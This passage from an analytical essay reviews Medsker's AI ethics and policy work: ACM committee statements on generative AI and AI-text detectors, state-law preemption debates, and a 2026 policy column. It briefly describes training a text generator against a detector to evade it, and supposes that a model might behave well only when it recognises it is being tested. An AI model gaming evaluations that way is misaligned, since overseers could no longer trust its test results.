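The comparison with medicine is weaker. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) counted at least 84 initiatives that had published principles for AI and noted that these principles were converging on something close to the four classic principles of medical ethics. He doubted that they would work as well in AI. Doctors have a shared aim, a duty to act in the patient's interest, long-established norms, tested ways of putting principles into practice, and strong legal and professional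 accountability. AI developers have none of these to the same degree. Unlike doctors, who cannot legally practice after losing their license, programmers can keep writing software after leaving the ACM.

The first issue of Medsker's own journal carried a version of this objection. In *Lessons learned from AI ethics principles for future actions*, Merve Hickok (2020) examined who was writing these principles. In one collection of 84 documents, private companies had produced 23%, slightly more than governments, and no African or South American country was represented in its own right. Hickok thought principles were useful because the public can hold a company to what it has promised. But she warned that voluntary commitments discourage binding law, and she called for accountability mechanisms "external to companies." Medsker included her article in a list of five from the first issue that he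 considered relevant to policy, which appears in ACM SIGAI's *GenAI*, a page from the blog's archive.

Two years later the journal published a much harsher critique, *The uselessness of AI ethics* (Munn, 2022). Munn called ethical principles "toothless" because companies face no consequences for ignoring them. He gave the example of a council Google announced in 2019, which would have reviewed the company's AI projects but had no power to stop them. He also cited an experiment in which McNamara and colleagues told software developers and students to consider the ACM's code of ethics. The participants' decisions did not differ discernibly from those of a control group.

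That result is uncomfortable for an officer of an ACM group, but it is stronger evidence against written codes than against Medsker's proposal. The participants only had to consider the code, whereas Medsker wanted colleagues, journals and the public to put pressure on people who behave badly, which gives them something to lose. He did not explain what would happen when a company decided to tolerate the criticism.

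Luke Munn and Medsker agree that legislation is slow. Medsker sees this as a reason to use other kinds of pressure in the meantime. Munn thinks it is why companies like to talk about ethics, since they can carry on as before while everyone discusses principles. *Politics by Automatic Means?* (2022) similarly argues that companies that write their own ethical rules and judge themselves by them have a conflict of interest, so only outside mechanisms can hold them to account.

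This criticism applies more to companies than to professional communities, and Medsker placed his hopes mainly in the communities. But many of their members work for the companies. Gebru's case showed how much that matters, and Google fired her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, in February 2021.

Medsker, MacIntyre and Hickok were among the 17 authors who responded in the journal with *Towards intellectual freedom in an AI Ethics Global Community* (Ebell, Baeza-Yates et al., 2021). The paper proposed collective action to support researchers who speak out, especially those from marginalized groups, and called for standards that the whole profession would accept. Self-regulation could hardly work without such support, because people who fear for their jobs are unlikely to criticize their employers. But a professional society cannot stop a company from firing a critic, and Medsker later gave more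 support to rules that governments can enforce.

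## Committee work and public positions, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Medsker became chair of the ACM's US Technology Policy Committee (USTPC), the renamed council he had joined in 2017. According to ACM's *Preeminent US Technology Policy Organization Announces New Leadership* (2023), the committee had more than 170 members from industry, universities and government. Medsker replaced Jeremy Epstein, who worked at the National Science Foundation, and began a two-year term alongside the vice chair, the cybersecurity lawyer Jody Westby.

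The committee explains computing to legislators, officials, courts and the public. Its volunteers comment on government plans, brief policymakers and write statements of principles. In July 2023, they sent the White House comments on national AI priorities. In a column that September, Medsker described the committee as "non-lobbying, and entirely apolitical." In practice, it seems to recommend kinds of rules without campaigning for particular bills.

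ACM lists Medsker as chair of its US Technology Policy Committee from 2023 to 2025 and as a member of the committee's executive committee in 2025. Those dates fit ACM's *US Technology Policy Committee Operating Procedures* (2025), under which ACM's president appoints a chair in odd-numbered years. The George Mason University profile that describes him as "presently Chair" is out of date.

### Two statements on generative AI

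Shortly before Medsker took over, the ACM's US and European policy committees jointly issued its main principles on generative AI, meaning programs that produce text, images or computer code. They were published on June 27, 2023. ACM SIGAI explained in a blog post that four of the eight principles addressed problems specific to generative AI: limits on use, ownership, control of personal data, and correcting errors. The other four adapted the ACM's 2022 principles for algorithms and covered transparency, the ability to audit a system and contest its results, environmental impact, and security and privacy.

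The principle on limits probably matters most, because it implies that some systems should not be used at all. The law firm Baker Botts summarized it in *Computer scientists release guidelines for developing and using generative AI*, writing that providers should assess a system's risks and consider a scale from minimum to unacceptable. Jeanna Matthews, who co-wrote the principles, gave examples of low-risk uses in BigDATAwire's *Regs Needed for High-Risk AI, ACM Says* (2023), such as asking ChatGPT for a poem, or for prose on a subject the user knows well enough to check. The same program is much riskier if a bank uses it to decide who gets a loan and nobody checks the answer.

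Medsker listed the principles in his September column among the committee's recent documents, but he did not claim to have written them.

He contributed more directly to the committee's next AI statement, which was about software that tries to detect whether a person or an AI produced something. ACM's *Can We Ensure That Systems for Detecting Generative AI Are Accurate* (2023) lists Simson Garfinkel as lead author and Medsker as one of 11 other main contributors. The committee concluded that a detector's output might give a useful first impression but was not proof, and that no available detector was reliable enough to be the only basis for a decision that could change someone's life or career.

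Even a fairly accurate detector can be unfair. Suppose 1,000 students each hand in an essay, and 50 of them used AI. The detector catches 40 of those 50 (80%) and wrongly flags 19 of the other 950 (2%). About a third of the 59 students it flags did nothing wrong.

Better detectors might not solve the problem for long. Garfinkel pointed out that developers could use a detector to build a generator that evades it. For instance, they could have the generator write many versions of a text, then train it on the ones the detector classifies as human-written.

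The committee accepted automatic rejection of images and other media if the risk of error was extremely low and people could appeal to a human. But it thought automatic rejection of written work was generally wrong in high-stakes settings, such as classroom assignments and applications for jobs or credit, even if people could appeal. It also wanted institutions to train the people who judge submissions, though people are not obviously better than software at recognizing AI text.

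Garfinkel made the technical argument to the press. Medsker, as chair, described the statement as part of a series meant to inform the public.

### State laws and federal preemption

Medsker took a more openly political position after he left the chair. A draft executive order that leaked from the Trump administration in late 2025 would have blocked states from enforcing their own AI rules. House leaders were also considering adding preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, to the annual defense bill. Medsker and Epstein responded in StateScoop with *Congress must preserve state authority in AI governance*. They identified themselves as members and former chairs of the USTPC but wrote under their own names, and they urged Congress and the president to reject specific proposals.

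Medsker and Epstein think a federal framework would be preferable, because businesses need to know what to expect. But they reject a moratorium that stops states from regulating AI before Congress has enacted a replacement. Medsker had suggested in 2021 that public pressure might work faster than regulation, but he and Epstein later warned that the bigger threat was "the absence of clear, enforceable safeguards."

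They predict that under a moratorium vendors would sell state agencies more unverified products, since officials often lack the expertise to tell a good system from hype. Costs would also rise because agencies would have to write protections into individual contracts. If ten agencies negotiate ten different testing clauses with the same vendor, the vendor faces the kind of patchwork that Congress wants to prevent. Some agencies might avoid useful AI altogether because they could not manage its risks.

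The predictions of too much buying and too little are compatible, since careless agencies could buy too much and careful ones too little. Medsker and Epstein offer no data for any of these predictions. The first also depends on how Congress words a moratorium, since a state that cannot regulate AI companies may still be free to test what it buys.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had argued that September for a single national policy. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025), he told a House subcommittee that more than 1,000 AI-related bills were pending across the country, over 130 of them in New York. Most bills never become law, so this figure exaggerates the problem. But companies would still have trouble if a few states defined a term like "high risk" differently, and small companies would find it hardest to pay for compliance.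 Thierer also pointed out that Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, had asked Congress to override his own state's AI law.

Medsker and Epstein appeal to Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state could serve as a laboratory for new policies "without risk to the rest of the country." Thierer thinks the comparison fails on the question of risk, because companies that sell nationally end up following the strictest large state. Medsker and Epstein do not answer this objection. It is strong against state rules for AI model developers but weak against a state's rules for its own police or schools.

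Thierer makes a similar distinction. He would stop states from regulating the most advanced models and put federal standards bodies in charge of them. States could still set rules for AI in law enforcement, education and elections, and enforce their general laws against fraud and discrimination. Many of the uses Medsker and Epstein mention, such as finding potholes and planning bike lanes, are also local.

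The harder disagreement is over whether states may act before anyone is hurt. If a landlord used AI to screen tenants and it unfairly rejected people from one neighborhood, Thierer's plan would let the state enforce its discrimination law against the landlord, but not require the developer to audit the software beforehand. Rejected tenants may never learn that software was involved, so a state that waited for complaints would miss many cases. This is a good argument for audits, but not for each state having its own kind.

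Congress has so far been reluctant to override the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium from a budget bill, and that December Congress left preemption out of the defense bill. President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025, directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill that would not override states' rules for their own purchase and use of AI. That exception covers much of what worried Medsker and Epstein.

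An executive order cannot repeal a state law. In March 2026, the White House released another policy aimed at blocking state AI laws, and draft legislation to override some of them was still circulating in Congress that October. Until Congress passes such legislation, states can generally enforce their AI laws unless a court stops them.

### The January 2026 column

In January 2026 Medsker reviewed the past year in AI policy for *AI Matters*. A version from March, AIhub's *Top AI ethics and policy issues of 2025* (2026), also credits Ella Scallan, an assistant editor at AIhub, so some of the wording may be hers. Like Medsker's earlier columns, the review is mostly summary but contains some judgments.

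The clearest of these is that safety depends on "the socio-technical context, not just model-level testing," which Medsker and Scallan attribute to Medsker's own *AI and Ethics Handbook* (2026). The socio-technical context includes both a technology and the people and institutions that use it. For example, a hospital program might correctly warn of 90 out of 100 dangerous infections. If tired nurses who have seen too many false alarms act on only half of the warnings, just 45 patients get help, a problem that testing the program alone would not reveal.

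Medsker's point is right for most everyday uses of AI, but some dangers depend much more on what the model can do. A model that can give working instructions for a biological weapon is dangerous wherever the wrong person can reach it, and better training for hospital staff won't reduce that danger.

Medsker and Scallan also report a "growing recognition" that an institution can be ethically justified in refusing to deploy generative AI. Here they are summarizing Tania Duarte and colleagues, who want institutions rather than individual users to decide when not to use it. Later in the column, they call support for resistance and refusal "an essential ethical goal" in their own voice. That goes further than saying refusal is sometimes acceptable, and they give little argument for it. Refusal can also hurt people, for example if a clinic turns down a tool that would have caught a disease.

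Medsker and Scallan predict in the column that 2026 might be the year when restraint becomes "a strategic necessity rather than just a moral choice." They reason that AI has advanced faster than institutions, labor markets and governments can adapt, so an organization that deploys it too quickly might damage itself as well as other people. They praise Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as one of the few leaders to call for explicit limits on deployment. They neither specify those limits nor call for companies to stop developing more capable models.

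The column is less reliable on European law. Medsker and Scallan write that in June 2025 the EU AI Act began requiring organizations to classify their systems by risk and conduct adversarial tests. They add that high-risk systems in employment, credit, education and public services "now face strict conformity assessments." In fact no set of duties under the Act started in June 2025, and the high-risk duties had not started at all. The Act's timetable was:

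| Date | What began or was due to begin |
| --- | --- |
| August 2024 | The Act entered into force |
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, and a duty to promote AI literacy |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models, including adversarial testing of the most powerful ones |
| August 2026 | Most duties for high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, credit and education |
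| August 2027 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices |

In November 2025, two months before the column, the European Commission had proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems. The mistake matters because Medsker and Scallan present 2025 as the year when AI regulation began to be enforced, but the main European rules for the systems most likely to affect someone's job or loan had not yet taken effect.

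They also credit the USTPC with influencing policy discussions in healthcare, finance and critical infrastructure. Medsker chaired the committee for part of 2025. It may well have had this influence, but the column offers no evidence for it and cites only a general list of the committee's publications for its work that year.

### The handbook and the George Mason group

It is unclear whether Medsker's *AI and Ethics Handbook* (2026) has come out. Booksellers have given at least three release dates, March 6, June 21 and August 13, and all three sellers described the book as not yet published. The dates suggest repeated delays, and AIhub was still calling the book "upcoming" in March.

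Medsker is the editor of the book, which aims to explain AI's ethical and policy problems in everyday language to readers with and without technical training. It runs to about 1,000 pages and has a list price of more than €400. The planned chapters range from bias, privacy and explainable AI to farming, religion and the entertainment industry. One is on state and local government, the subject of his article with Epstein. The publisher's description also mentions self-regulation and possible legislation.

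At George Mason University, Medsker directs the Science & Technology Ethics Policy (STEP) Collaborative, part of the university's Center for Assurance Research and Engineering. The center's list of STEP members includes Amarda Shehu, the university's chief AI officer, and J.P. Auffret, the center's director, who earned a physics doctorate at American University. Several members also work with Medsker outside STEP. Anthony Rhem and Farhana Faruqe were founding members of the editorial board of *AI and Ethics*, and Sumit Virmani wrote chapters for the handbook.

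The list describes the members' careers but no joint projects, reports or events, so STEP may be mainly a network of people interested in the same questions.

### Alignment and catastrophic risk

Medsker has written much more about how institutions use AI than about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims people intend. A section of the January column with "alignment" in its heading is mostly about testing. Medsker and Scallan write that AI safety has become "a structured engineering discipline," with independent auditors and evaluation centers. That description is generous, since developers still have no dependable way to confirm that an advanced model is aligned.

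They also report that leading laboratories have widely adopted tests for deception, persuasion and long-term planning. These tests are directly relevant to alignment because a model that can recognize a test and plan ahead might behave well only while people are checking, and its good results would then prove little. Medsker and Scallan do not discuss this possibility. On AI agents, which take actions instead of only answering questions, they mention predictability but concentrate on oversight and who is responsible.

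The June 2023 principles contain the strongest warning about catastrophe connected with Medsker's committee. They refer to "significant or even catastrophic harm" and add that existing safeguards will probably not be enough. Medsker was not yet chair, so this is better evidence of the ACM's position than of his. The 2020 editorial, which carries his name, briefly mentions a threat to human existence.

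Medsker does not estimate the chance of a catastrophe or describe how people might lose control of an AI system in either the StateScoop article or the January column. The article mentions California's new AI law, which requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, but he and Epstein defend state authority with examples from housing, health and policing. The handbook's planned contents include chapters on safety and general intelligence, but no chapter title mentions alignment or catastrophic risk.
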